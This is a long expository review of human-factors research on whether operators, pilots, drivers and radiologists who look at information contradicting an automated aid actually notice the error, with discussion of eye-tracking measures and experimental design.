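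The correction also applies to people who say they noticed nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, briefly showed people a cross and asked which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared. About 29 percent of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual, but 63.6 percent of these people correctly chose whether the line had been on the left or the right. With two options, the correction gives (0.636 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 27 percent.

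The 27 percent figure comes from a correction that assumes people either know the answer or know nothing. Each person answered only once, so the experiment cannot show whether 27 percent of them saw the line and the rest saw nothing, or all of them had a faint impression of where it was. Nartker and colleagues draw their conclusions about the group, which they treat statistically as one "super subject".

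The assumption that people guess evenly can also fail. When Nartker and colleagues asked whether a line was red or blue, participants favoured "blue". Operators who know the flow is normally about 40 would tend to guess 40 without reading the gauge, while those who believe the pump has failed might guess near zero. Researchers can estimate these tendencies by asking the same question of people who could not see the gauge.

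### What to compare the result with

A detection rate of 62.5 percent among people who looked could be good or bad, depending on how hard the error was to spot. The most informative comparison is with people who face the same readings without an aid. In the invented experiment, another 40 operators could be shown the same panel without the aid and asked whether pump 2 was working. If 38 of them said it was, the aid's false message would be the likely cause of most of the misses. If only 22 did, the main problem would be the panel or the operators' training.

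Researchers also need to know whether people could read the value. They can ask a separate group to look at the gauge for as long as the operators typically did and read the number aloud. If a fifth of this group gets it wrong, inattention may not be needed to explain the seven misreports among the 32 people who looked. Researchers should also check a log of the display to confirm that the value was visible at the time.

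A knowledge test helps to explain why the three operators who reported the flow saw no conflict. The researchers can ask how much water a failed pump delivers. An operator who answers "almost none" knew enough to see the conflict and probably never compared the reading with the diagnosis. One who doesn't know may have compared them and seen nothing wrong. Mumaw and Billman give an example from a study by Sarter and colleagues, who asked pilots how the autopilot's vertical modes behave, to see whether the pilots knew enough to act on what they had looked at.

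The order of the questions matters because a later question can give away the answer to an earlier one. Nartker and colleagues always asked whether people had noticed anything before telling them that a line had appeared and asking where it was. At the plant, the researchers could start with an open question about why the operator accepted the diagnosis, then ask what the flow reading was, whether any reading conflicted with the diagnosis, and finally how a failed pump behaves. The two operators who blamed a stuck gauge would have to say so in answer to the open question, because if they mentioned it only after the researchers had pointed out the conflict, it might be an excuse they had just thought of. Using the same order for everyone also means that no operator gets a hint that another lacks.

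Researchers who use false diagnoses also need to know how often people reject correct ones, because some people will reject a diagnosis for no good reason. If operators reject 10 percent of correct diagnoses, general distrust would produce about one rejection among the eight who did not look, so the one detection in that group would not be evidence that the operator used peripheral vision or memory.

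People can also lean the other way and hold back. In one of their experiments, Nartker and colleagues found that 71 percent of people who saw an unexpected object said that they had noticed something, as did 7 percent of people who saw no such object. They measured the lean with a standard formula:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. The result was 0.45, and a positive value means people tend to answer "no". They may doubt what they saw, or worry that reporting it would suggest they were neglecting their main task. An operator who senses that a reading is odd may keep quiet for the same reasons, so "I didn't notice anything" is weak evidence that she processed nothing.

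### One critical event per person

Experiments on missed errors tend to be small because each person can be surprised only once. After an operator has noticed an error in the aid's output, or a researcher has asked her what the flow gauge showed, she has a reason to watch that gauge. Nartker and colleagues therefore gave each participant a single critical trial, and needed about 25,000 participants across five experiments. They could recruit that many because the task was short and ran online.

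This isn't possible in a flight simulator. Zaal and colleagues booked each pilot for three and a half hours. They planned for 24 pilots, recruited 19 and got usable gaze data from 17. When they split these pilots by whether they had handled a given problem successfully, some of the unsuccessful groups were very small. They ran no statistical tests on these comparisons and advised caution about them.

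The people who look and miss are usually the most interesting group in such a study, but they make up only 12 of the 40 operators in the invented experiment. Seven of the 12 misreported the flow, and the Wilson interval for that share runs from 32 to 81 percent, so the researchers could not say whether most of these misses involved a misreported value. Even estimating the simpler figure of 62.5 percent to within five percentage points would require about 360 people who looked. If four in five people look, the researchers would need to recruit about 450 operators.

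Researchers can save effort by exposing each participant to several errors. Zaal and colleagues gave each pilot 15 problems over four simulated flights. They told the pilots that the study was about how pilot activities contribute to safety and did not mention monitoring. Still, a first officer who has heard the captain make several mistakes within an hour will probably watch him more closely than on an ordinary flight.

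If a study repeats false diagnoses, more operators are likely to look at the gauge (L) after the first one, and those who look are more likely to compare it with the aid's message. P(D given L) would then rise even though the aid and the display had not changed. Someone who has seen the aid get 50 diagnoses right also has more reason to trust the next one than someone who has seen 5, so the number of correct cases before the error should be similar to what people would meet at work.

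Researchers can place the critical event at the end of a session, as Drew and colleagues did with the gorilla. If they repeat errors, they can report the first one separately and move the contradicting value to a different gauge each time. They also have to allow for correlation between responses from the same person. Suppose 40 operators each receive five false diagnoses, and any two responses from the same operator have a correlation of 0.3. The 200 responses then estimate the average detection rate about as precisely as 200 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 91, independent responses would. Only 40 of the 200 come from operators who have not yet seen the aid make a mistake.

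## Do people who look at the contradicting data catch the error?

Several research teams have run experiments like the invented one at the plant, in which they introduced an error and recorded who looked at the information that could expose it. Many of the people who looked still missed the error. How much this shows about verification depends on what they had to notice and on what the researchers counted as looking and as detecting the error.

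### Pilots and an out-of-place flight mode

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) studied 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots. Each pilot flew for an hour in a full simulator while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers tampered with the mode annunciator, a strip on the primary flight display that shows which automatic flight modes are active. According to *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), they made the annunciator show a mode that would not normally appear at that stage of the flight, once during the climb and twice during the descent.

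Between 10 and 12 pilots fixated the annunciator on each of the three occasions. One of them noticed early in the descent that the mode was wrong, and none did on the other two occasions. The numbers are small, but the Wilson interval for a detection rate of 0 out of 12 is only 0 to 24 percent. Fixating the annunciator was therefore poor evidence that a pilot had realised what was odd about it.

In another event, the pilots triggered the problem themselves when they followed an instruction to enter a new cruising altitude into the flight computer. This switched the autopilot to VNAV ALT, a mode in which the aircraft does not begin its descent automatically at the planned point. Mumaw and Billman report that 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, 9 had fixated the VNAV ALT annunciation. So at least 69 percent of the pilots who looked at it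 did not correct the mode in time (9 of 13, if all four who corrected it had also looked).

The pilots spent only 2.5 percent of their time on the annunciator. Their glances at it lasted 0.40 seconds on average, compared with 0.60 seconds for other parts of the primary flight display. The plant operator's look at the flow gauge also lasted 0.40 seconds. Sarter suggests that the pilots' glances may be short because the labels are easy to read, or because pilots judge what the automation is doing mainly from how the aircraft behaves.

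### Did the pilots fail to see the mode or to understand it?

Many of the pilots whose aircraft flew past the descent point were surprised, which makes it unlikely that they had noticed the mode and were planning to deal with it later. But their surprise does not show whether they had failed to take in the label or had read it correctly without knowing what VNAV ALT does.

To separate these explanations, the researchers asked the pilots how each VNAV mode behaves. They concluded that gaps in the pilots' understanding of complex modes contributed to the failures, and that pilots sometimes did not process an annunciation deeply enough to see what it implied for the flight. The test may have overstated what the pilots knew during the flight, because they took it afterward, and a pilot who had just watched the aircraft miss its descent had a clue to the answer.

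Knowledge also matters for the modes that the experimenters planted in the climb and descent, because a pilot has to know which mode should be there to notice a wrong one. Mumaw, Billman and Feary, in *Analysis of Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, argue that monitoring is "sense making" and should not be equated with scanning. They say a skilled pilot usually expects a certain value before looking at an indication, and is surprised to see a different one. A pilot who doesn't clearly expect a particular mode has nothing to compare the label with, and would probably miss the error even after a longer look.

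The study is weaker evidence about verification than about looking, because what the pilots missed was in the automation's own output, not in the raw data. The modes planted in the climb and descent did not affect how the aircraft flew, so a pilot who checked the airspeed and altitude would have correctly found that everything was normal. Suppose the status line of the plant's cooling controller read "winter programme" in July while every pump and temperature was as it should be. An operator who looked at the gauges would have verified that the cooling worked, but might never mention the status line. The mode changed the flight only in the cruise event, and the problem appeared late in the raw data, when the aircraft stayed level at the point where it should have started down.

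Some aviation researchers nevertheless use the word "verified" for a look alone. In a 2006 simulator study by Björklund and colleagues, which Sarter summarises, 12 pilots went through 418 mode changes. The study counted a change as visually verified if a pilot looked at the annunciator afterwards. Pilots looked within 10 seconds for 47 percent of the changes, after 10 to 20 seconds for another 13 percent, and never for the remaining 40 percent.

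Some of these looks may have had nothing to do with the change. In Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, airline pilots flew in a NASA simulator. The pilot flying looked at the annunciator every 9.5 seconds on average and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds, and they looked slightly less than usual around a mode change. If looks occurred at random at those rates, the pilot flying would look at least once in about 65 percent of all ten-second periods, and the pilot monitoring in about 91 percent, whether or not the mode had changed. A count of looks after an event should therefore be compared with how often the same people look when nothing has happened.

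### Opening every value and accepting a false diagnosis

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, ran an experiment much closer to the plant example, because the information that contradicted the aid was raw data. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise AutoCAMS, a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system automatically regulates oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, such as a valve that leaks or sticks open, an alarm comes on. The operator has to work out which of nine faults has occurred, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. Throughout, the students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

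Fourteen of the students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 had an aid that gave a diagnosis as soon as the alarm came on. For a third of them the aid did nothing more, for another third it also recommended actions, and for the rest it carried them out once the student agreed. The students could check the aid's diagnosis against the readings, which were hidden until they clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph and then stayed visible for ten seconds. Two to four values were enough to check most diagnoses, but the most complex faults also required the student to intervene in the system and see what happened. The researchers worked out which steps each diagnosis required and computed the share that each student completed, which is essentially the verification score from the plant example.

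The students had a four-and-a-half-hour training session and passed a test on identifying and managing the faults. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. On the second day, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave a false diagnosis.

While the aid was still correct, the students scored 93.5 percent on average, so they were checking almost everything they needed to. Yet 18 of the 42 (43 percent) accepted the false diagnosis. The amount of help the aid gave made no significant difference. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. If the aid had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 2 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test). The readings were evidently clear enough for a trained person to diagnose the fault, and the aid's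 message probably caused most of the misses.

Of the 18 students who accepted the false diagnosis, 11 had opened every value they needed to reject it. Even if all 24 students who rejected it had been equally thorough, 31 percent of the thorough students (11 of 35) would have missed the error. The students who missed it did not score significantly lower than those who caught it. As an indicator of detection, complete checking had a specificity of only 39 percent, because just 7 of the 18 students who missed the error had left a needed value unopened.

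The two groups did differ in how long they spent on each value, but only when the readings contradicted the aid. Students who caught the false diagnosis slowed down then, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. While the aid was correct, both groups had spent about the same time per value. The extra time may have helped students notice the conflict, or they may have slowed down because they had already noticed it.

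### Why did thorough students miss the error?

Manzey and colleagues call their preferred explanation "looking-but-not-seeing". They think these students kept opening the values, as they had been trained to, but no longer paid attention to what the values showed. This is plausible because, during the 18 correct diagnoses that came before, opening the values had never changed what a student did next.

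Poor understanding is an unlikely alternative explanation in this experiment. Nearly all the students without an aid could interpret the readings. The students who had an aid worked without it in the last part of the session, and they diagnosed faults about as accurately then as they had at the start. The 747 pilots, by contrast, had gaps in their knowledge of the modes they missed.

It is harder to rule out that some students saw the conflict and decided to trust the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues argue that a student who notices a contradiction should hesitate over it, and that the students who missed the error did not hesitate. But this comparison uses an average over the whole group, including the seven who had not opened everything, so two or three students could have seen the conflict and quickly dismissed it without changing the average much. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that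 the data are "not fully conclusive", and in a second experiment they questioned people immediately after the false diagnosis.

The data also don't fully support the name "looking-but-not-seeing", because the researchers logged mouse clicks and did not track eyes. A student who clicks on a tank probably looks at it in order to click. But the level then stays on the screen for ten seconds, during which the student could be entering the carbon dioxide value or rereading the aid's message. Some of the 11 may have opened a value and never looked at the number. An eye tracker with a small enough area of interest might have shown this, and those students would then have been examples of the weak claim. The time spent per value has the same limitation, since it measures how fast someone worked, not how long they looked at a reading.

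This matters less for a researcher who wants to measure verification with click logs. If 11 people can open everything they need and still accept a false diagnosis, a log showing that someone opened everything does not show that they checked it, regardless of where they looked.

### Drivers who crashed into something they were looking at

The AutoCAMS students had to work out what several readings meant together, whereas almost anyone can recognise a stationary car in the lane ahead as a danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether drivers supervising an automated car would avoid such an obstacle. After half an hour of uneventful driving on a test track, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) crashed while looking at the object. Reminders had kept the drivers'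 eyes on the road, and some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, but neither prevented the crashes.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) gives more details about these drivers. The stationary car was a balloon. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, following the car in front at up to 70 kilometres an hour and doing nothing to avoid the balloon. The researchers had told participants that they might need to intervene, for example if there was an object in the lane. The balloon first came into view about 11 seconds before the participants' car would reach it. The car in front then hid it again until about 3 seconds before impact, when it was 60 metres away.

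A car braking hard from 70 kilometres an hour needs about 24 metres to stop, so a driver who relied on the brakes alone had just under two seconds to start braking. Some of the drivers who crashed may have recognised the danger but responded too late.

Pipkorn and colleagues looked for the delay by going through video of the drivers frame by frame. They noted when each driver first seemed surprised, for example by changing expression or sitting up, and when the driver took hold of the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed were generally later at every stage, including the first sign of surprise, and some never put their hands on the wheel. The delay therefore began before they steered or braked. A late sign of surprise may mean either that the driver was slow to recognise the object, or that the driver recognised it at once but was slow to realise that the car was not going to avoid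 it.

Victor and colleagues favour the second explanation and attribute the crashes to a mismatch of expectations, in which drivers see the object but predict that the automation will handle it. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and 95 percent of those who crashed said they had expected it to act. But 74 percent of the drivers who avoided the object had also expected this or been unsure, so expecting the car to act did not by itself lead to a crash. The researchers also asked about trust after the event, when a driver who had just hit a balloon car might rather say "I trusted the system" than "I wasn't paying attention".

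People may look at a problem and not act because they failed to see it or because they expected it to resolve itself or have an explanation, and both can leave the same gaze record. A driver who waits for the car to swerve has attended to the object and encoded it but has not concluded that it requires any action, whereas a driver whose mind is elsewhere has failed to attend to it. The same ambiguity applies to the AutoCAMS students. A student who is sure that the aid is right may read a contradictory tank level correctly and assume that there must be some explanation for it.

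The driving task also differs from checking a diagnosis because the automation gave the drivers no statement to compare with the road, so their mistake was an omission error. They could see the raw data, but nothing indicated when to check it.

### When more checking went with better detection

In other studies, people who looked more at the relevant information did better. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues that used essentially the same simulation. In one, 21 percent of participants followed the aid's false diagnosis, and in the other 75 percent did. Those who followed it had generally not checked the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority of those who had checked everything followed it.

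The results of these experiments are compatible with those of the later one. When some people check thoroughly and others barely check at all, checking can help predict who will catch an error. In the later experiment, nearly all the students checked nearly everything, so their checking scores varied too little to explain much. Even if checking predicts detection in one group, it may not do so in a group that follows a strict checking procedure.

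Sarter describes a simulator experiment by van Dijk and colleagues (2011) in which the raw data themselves were wrong. Six crews of two Airbus pilots took part. The captain's and the first officer's displays began to show different airspeeds, and the difference slowly grew. The pilots did not know this would happen. The more time they spent looking at each other's display, the sooner they noticed the problem.

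Gaze may have been informative here because a captain, who has an equivalent display directly in front of them, has few reasons to look at the first officer's airspeed except to compare it with their own. A look across the cockpit is therefore better evidence of a comparison than a look at the flow gauge, which an operator might glance at for many reasons. The causation could also be reversed, since a pilot who already suspected a discrepancy would look across more often to confirm it.

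Manzey and colleagues cite a similar result from Schriver and colleagues (2008). Experts attended more to cues relevant to a failure when a failure was present, and people who attended more to these cues made more accurate decisions. This measure has an advantage over a total count of looks because it covers only the relevant cues and compares occasions with and without a failure. If attention to a cue rises only when the cue indicates a fault, the person has probably taken in some of what it shows.

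However, more looking can accompany worse performance. Brams and colleagues (2018), whose study Sarter also summarises, asked 30 airline pilots and 28 people who had never flown to find malfunctions on a cockpit instrument panel. Participants who performed poorly looked more often than those who performed well because they searched the panel more exhaustively. The pilots' looks were shorter than the novices', but the pilots looked at the relevant areas more often. Scoring participants by how much of the panel they covered would have ranked some of the least successful highest.

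### Traffic that nobody mentioned

The 2013 NASA experiment that Dill and Young's figures come from also produced cases that the researchers interpreted as inattentional blindness. Ten airline crews flew more than 230 simulated approaches to Memphis. On 27 or 28 of them (the paper gives both numbers), another aircraft strayed into the crew's path. Its symbol appeared on the navigation display, a map of the route and the surrounding traffic. On 13 of these approaches, neither pilot commented on the other aircraft as it closed in. In seven of the 13, the crew dealt with the conflict only at low altitude, after the other aircraft had landed ahead of them. In the remaining six, they never mentioned it.

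Dill and Young examined the 30 seconds after each conflict began. At least one pilot was looking at the navigation display for about 8 of those seconds (27 percent). The average look lasted 3.5 to 4 seconds, which Dill and Young considered long enough to spot the conflict. They concluded that crews had watched the traffic without "seeing" the loss of separation.

The eye-tracking data do not quite support this conclusion, because the area of interest was the whole navigation display. The crews had instructions to follow one particular aircraft at a set distance, and could have spent those 8 seconds looking at its symbol and never looked at the intruder. Dill and Young include this among their possible explanations. If it is right, the crews resembled the people who missed the gorilla while counting basketball passes, although the data don't show whether the crews looked at the intruder.

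Detection also varied widely with the type of conflict. Crews commented on the other aircraft in nine flights out of ten when it converged early, near the point where the two routes merged, but in one out of seven when it turned sharply across their path later in the approach. Dill and Young suggest pilots may have taken some conflicts for a normal part of the scenario or a quirk of the simulator. They also think crews had come to expect an alert for anything this serious, much as the drivers expected the car to act.

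In a larger study, *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were correct 70, 85 and 95 percent of the time. Participants overlooked the automation's misses, when it gave no message about a real problem, about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, which did come with a message. They spread their gaze fairly evenly over the three displays, and their detection of failures hardly varied with a display's reliability.

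This fits the earlier expectation that omission errors are the greater danger for someone watching a panel without knowing what to look for. But an even spread of gaze over a whole session does not show whether someone looked at the right display during a particular failure, so we cannot tell from this study how many of the missed failures people had looked at.

### What a missed planted error can mean

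Detection is a better criterion than most because researchers who plant an error know exactly what was wrong and when, but they still have to decide what counts as noticing it. In the 747 study, pilots who looked at the planted modes showed no surprise or confusion and did not intervene. The aircraft kept flying normally, though, so a pilot could have noticed an odd label, seen that it was harmless and said nothing. Dill and Young counted silence as a sign that a crew had missed the traffic, but their list of flights includes one in which the pilots made no comment and "determined it was safe to land". That crew may well have seen the other aircraft and judged it no threat.

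Operators also have good reason to doubt a reading that contradicts a system with a perfect record, because from their point of view a misreading or a faulty sensor is more likely than a system failure. This is especially true in a simulator, where participants know that some things will not behave as they do in a real aircraft. Waiting for more evidence can be sensible, but it counts as a miss if the experiment ends before the operator responds. On the test track the wait lasted 3 seconds, and in the 747 study a pilot had until the planned descent to correct the mode.

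General distrust of the aid can explain only a few of the detections in the AutoCAMS experiment. When the aid was right, students who had it got close to 100 percent of diagnoses right, so they almost never rejected a correct one. The 24 who rejected the false diagnosis had therefore probably found something wrong with it.

The detection rates in these experiments also depend on the particular error. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers showed surprise earlier at the balloon car than at the garbage bag because the balloon car was larger, and the NASA crews' detection rate ranged from one in seven to nine in ten within a single experiment. The experiments show that looking at the data doesn't guarantee detection, but an airline or a plant can't use them to estimate how often its own staff look at a fault and miss it.

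Telling people that a fault is coming changes the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. In a simulator experiment by van de Merwe and colleagues (2012), which Sarter describes, 12 Airbus pilots learned during a break that a malfunction would follow. Before the break, they looked mostly at the primary flight and navigation displays. Afterwards, they shifted to the screen that shows the state of the aircraft's systems, and their eyes moved in a less predictable order. Crews whose scanning was more structured and more widely distributed diagnosed the fault, a fuel leak, faster and more accurately.

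That result shows how crews search for a fault once they know there is one. It doesn't reliably show whether they would have noticed the leak on an ordinary flight, when they might not have been looking at the systems screen. The researchers gave the AutoCAMS students a milder warning by telling them to check every diagnosis. This probably raised their scores above what unsupervised operators would achieve, and it may have caused some of the clicks they made without thinking.

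## Does a longer look mean deeper processing?

The length of a look is not enough to show whether someone is checking. In the AutoCAMS experiment, the students who caught the false diagnosis slowed down over the contradictory readings, but people also look longer for other reasons. If the plant operator spends two seconds on the flow gauge instead of 400 milliseconds, she may be comparing the reading with the aid's message, but she may also be struggling to read a dirty dial, wondering what flow has to do with the fault, or thinking about something else. Short looks are no easier to interpret, because an experienced operator can read the gauge quickly, while a careless one may look at it without taking in the reading.

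### Short looks by skilled pilots

*Does effective gaze behavior lead to enhanced performance* (Brams, Hooge and colleagues, 2018) had pilots and non-pilots look for malfunctions in 16 half-minute clips of a cockpit instrument panel. In 12 of the clips, one instrument froze, and the task was to click on it. The 24 pilots with usable gaze data scored 64 percent for accuracy and the 26 non-pilots 48 percent. Yet the pilots' visits to an area of the display were shorter, averaging 508 milliseconds compared with 682 for the non-pilots.

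The less accurate group looked at the instruments for longer at a time, which suggests that longer looks don't mean deeper processing. Brams and colleagues favour the explanation that experts take in familiar information faster. Mumaw and Billman mention the same idea and add that a pilot who reads instruments quickly has more attention left for other work.

Among both pilots and non-pilots, the eight most accurate people and the eight least accurate made visits of similar length. With only eight people in each subgroup, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The least accurate pilots looked more often than the most accurate pilots (85 visits per area on average, compared with 68), but the least accurate non-pilots did not look more often than the most accurate ones.

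The averages also cover every area of the display, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the instrument that had failed. A single visit may not have been enough to spot the fault, since a frozen altimeter looks normal until the aircraft has climbed or descended. On average, pilots first looked at the failed instrument 2.7 seconds after it froze, but took 9.4 seconds to click on it. These two averages may come from different sets of clips, because the pilots did not find every fault, but the gap suggests that many of them had to come back to the instrument. If so, the length of any one visit is a poor measure of how well they checked it.

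Very long looks can have mundane causes. In the NASA simulator study, looks of more than eight seconds at the mode annunciator were rare. Dill and Young inspected them and found that crews had been asking questions about the display, the monitoring pilot had been reading out the aircraft's state, or the eye tracker had assigned the gaze to the wrong area. A crew asking questions may be uncertain, but a pilot reading out the modes is doing the job well, and a calibration error means the pilot may not have been looking at the annunciator at all.

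### Sorting missed nodules by looking time

The best-known attempt to infer processing from looking time comes from radiology. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the nodules they missed into three groups. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019), in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, describe the criteria and the results:

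| Gaze on the missed nodule | Name of the error | What it supposedly means | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search error | The clinician never looked at the nodule. | 30 percent |
| Less than 600 milliseconds | Recognition error | The clinician looked but did not pick the nodule out from the background. | 25 percent |
| More than 600 milliseconds | Decision error | The clinician picked it out but wrongly dismissed it. | 45 percent |

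Under this scheme, an operator who looked at the flow gauge for 400 milliseconds and accepted the false diagnosis made a recognition error. If she had looked for two seconds, her error would count as a decision error, like those of the operators who saw the conflict and blamed a stuck gauge.

The category of search errors relies on a weak assumption, that people rarely process what they don't look at. It also depends on what counts as a look. Kundel and colleagues counted any fixation within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, which at a viewing distance of 60 centimetres covers a circle almost 6 centimetres across. The other two categories need a stronger assumption, that a clinician who looks for longer than 600 milliseconds has recognised the nodule and one who looks for less has not.

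There is some evidence that radiologists look longer at missed nodules because something about them differs from healthy tissue. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, reports that radiologists make 50 to 80 percent of their correct decisions to pass over a healthy area within the first second of fixating it. When they fixated a nodule but missed it, they looked at it for 3.1 seconds on average. If these nodules had looked just like healthy tissue to them, the times should have been similar. However, the radiologists may have spent those three seconds trying and failing to make out a faint shape, which would be a recognition error.

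The same review describes an experiment in which readers viewed an X-ray a second time with marks on the places where they had looked for a long time. Their performance rose by 16 percent, while a second viewing without marks did not help. Long looks can therefore help locate missed nodules even if nobody knows what the reader was thinking. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, note that showing people where they have looked has not always helped in other settings.

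### Why 600 milliseconds?

The threshold itself has much weaker support. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the threshold between recognition and decision errors at about half a second, and other researchers have used a full second. A miss after a 700-millisecond look would be a decision error under the half-second threshold and a recognition error under the one-second one.

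To validate any of these limits, researchers need evidence of recognition that does not come from looking time. *Detection or decision errors?*, a later study of missed lung cancers, found that radiologists had looked at most of the nodules they missed, for more than three times the minimum duration "thought to be associated with detection". It concluded that most errors were failures of decision. That conclusion depends on the assumed minimum, because the study provides no separate evidence that the radiologists recognised the nodules.

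Experiments with brief exposures offer an independent test. Wu and Wolfe describe one in which Kundel and Nodine showed radiologists X-rays for 200 milliseconds. The radiologists classified about 70 percent correctly, although they were nearly perfect with unlimited time. When Carmody, Nodine and Kundel varied the exposure within the first half-second, performance stopped improving after about 240 milliseconds. So people can recognise some abnormalities in well under 600 milliseconds. A radiologist who recognises a nodule after 250 milliseconds and dismisses it at 500 has made a wrong decision, but the scheme would count this as a failure of recognition.

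Radiologists' remarks while reading X-rays provide another test. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, in *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, studied why radiologists more often miss one abnormality when the image contains another. They had 20 observers read 58 chest X-rays twice, once with an added artificial nodule and once without, and say aloud what they were focusing on. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, classifying the misses by these remarks produced a smaller share of decision errors than classifying them by looking time. So some long looks probably did not involve recognition. The test is imperfect because the observers made fewer such misses when they had to talk, and because a radiologist can consider a shape and dismiss it without mentioning it.

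Adamo and colleagues object to any single threshold because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. That variation makes it hard to compare errors across types of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that decision errors are the most common type in lung screening with chest X-rays but relatively rare with CT scans, while most errors in a virtual fly-through of the colon are recognition errors. These differences may be real, since structures overlap less in CT, which could make a nodule easier to identify once someone looks at it. But a fixed threshold would also produce differences if recognition took longer in some images than in others.

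The gorilla in the lung scan is an easier case. Wu and Wolfe report that the five images containing it were on the screen for nearly six seconds on average, but radiologists fixated the gorilla for only 329 milliseconds. Wu and Wolfe classify most of these misses as recognition errors. That must be right, but mainly because a radiologist who recognised a gorilla would mention it. If a radiologist looked at a faint nodule for 329 milliseconds and didn't report it, it would be less clear whether they had failed to recognise it or had decided not to report it.

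### Exploring and exploiting

Dehais and colleagues (2015) applied a similar idea to pilots, using individual fixations instead of total looking time. As Mumaw and Billman describe it, they compared the number of saccades and short fixations (around 100 milliseconds) with the number of long fixations (more than 240 milliseconds). Written as a ratio, this is:

explore/exploit ratio = (saccades + short fixations) ÷ long fixations

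A high value counts as exploring, or searching for information, and a low value as exploiting, which supposedly involves deeper processing.

The lower cut-off is plausible, because 100 milliseconds is brief even for reading. The upper one is harder to defend, because 240 milliseconds is an ordinary length for a fixation in reading and so does not distinguish unusually thorough looks. The exposure experiments offer some indirect support for it, because performance on X-rays levelled off at about the same duration. But the match may be a coincidence. At most, it shows that 240 milliseconds is long enough to take in a good deal, not that a pilot who fixates for that long has done so.

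The ratio can also fall because an operator's mind wanders. Suppose that she makes 20 saccades, 5 short fixations and 10 long ones in a few seconds of active monitoring, for a ratio of 2.5. When her mind wanders, her eyes move less, and over the same length of time she makes 10 saccades, 2 short fixations and 8 long ones. The ratio drops to 1.5, which would suggest deeper processing of the display. This is a realistic risk, because longer fixations did accompany mindless reading in the experiment with *Sense and Sensibility*. To support the labels, researchers would have to show that pilots know more about the values they "exploited" than about those they "explored".

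### Does noticing an error lengthen the look?

Even where longer looks go with better detection, they may not cause it. *Seeing isn’t necessarily believing* (2020), a study of how misleading case histories affect radiologists, stresses the importance of "spending sufficient time visually fixating on potential abnormalities", which assumes that the time helps. But a person who notices something odd has a reason to keep looking at it, so the longer look could equally be a result of noticing.

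In the invented experiment at the plant, 32 operators looked at the flow gauge and 20 of them detected the error. Suppose all 32 took 400 milliseconds to read the gauge, and the 20 who noticed the conflict looked for another 600 milliseconds while they worked out what was wrong. Looking time would then separate the two groups perfectly, at 1,000 milliseconds for operators who detected the error and 400 for those who missed it. But making the other 12 look for the full 1,000 milliseconds would not help them if they were not comparing the reading with the diagnosis.

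Radiologists' mistakes fit this account. According to *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, radiologists' fixations cluster both on real nodules that they report and on healthy areas that they wrongly report as nodules. They seem to look longer at areas they find suspicious, whether or not the suspicion is justified.

Berbaum makes a more direct comparison in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*. Radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an added nodule, and were worse at finding the real abnormalities when the nodule was present. They gazed for 9.4 seconds at abnormalities they missed with the nodule present, and for 9.5 seconds at abnormalities they found without it. These times exclude any looks after they reported the abnormality. Berbaum concludes that shorter looking did not cause these misses. But the radiologists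 had enough time in those nine seconds, and an extra half-second could still matter to an operator who usually glances at a gauge for 400 milliseconds.

Longer looking and deeper processing may each cause the other in the same look. A little more time may let the operator sense that 40 is odd, and she then looks longer because of it.

### Limiting the viewing time

An experimenter could test whether looking longer helps people notice the conflict or results from noticing it by controlling how long they can see the reading. At the plant, the flow value could disappear 400 milliseconds after the operator's eyes reach it for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and stay visible for the others. If looking longer helps, the first group should detect fewer false diagnoses. If people who detect the error notice it within 400 milliseconds and only then look longer, both groups should detect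 about the same number.

A gauge that suddenly went blank would alert the operator, so values should disappear throughout the session. The experimenter could randomly vary how long they stay visible during the correct diagnoses, so that participants don't learn to expect a fixed interval, and apply the 400-millisecond limit only to the flow reading in the critical trial. Participants should not be able to reopen that reading. A meaningless pattern should replace the number, because an image can persist briefly in the visual system after it leaves the screen.

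This design limits how long an operator can look, but once she has read "40" she can go on comparing it with the diagnosis in her head. If detection stays the same, she did not need to keep looking, but she may have noticed the conflict after the 400 milliseconds had passed. A response deadline would narrow down when she noticed it, but could cause hasty mistakes.

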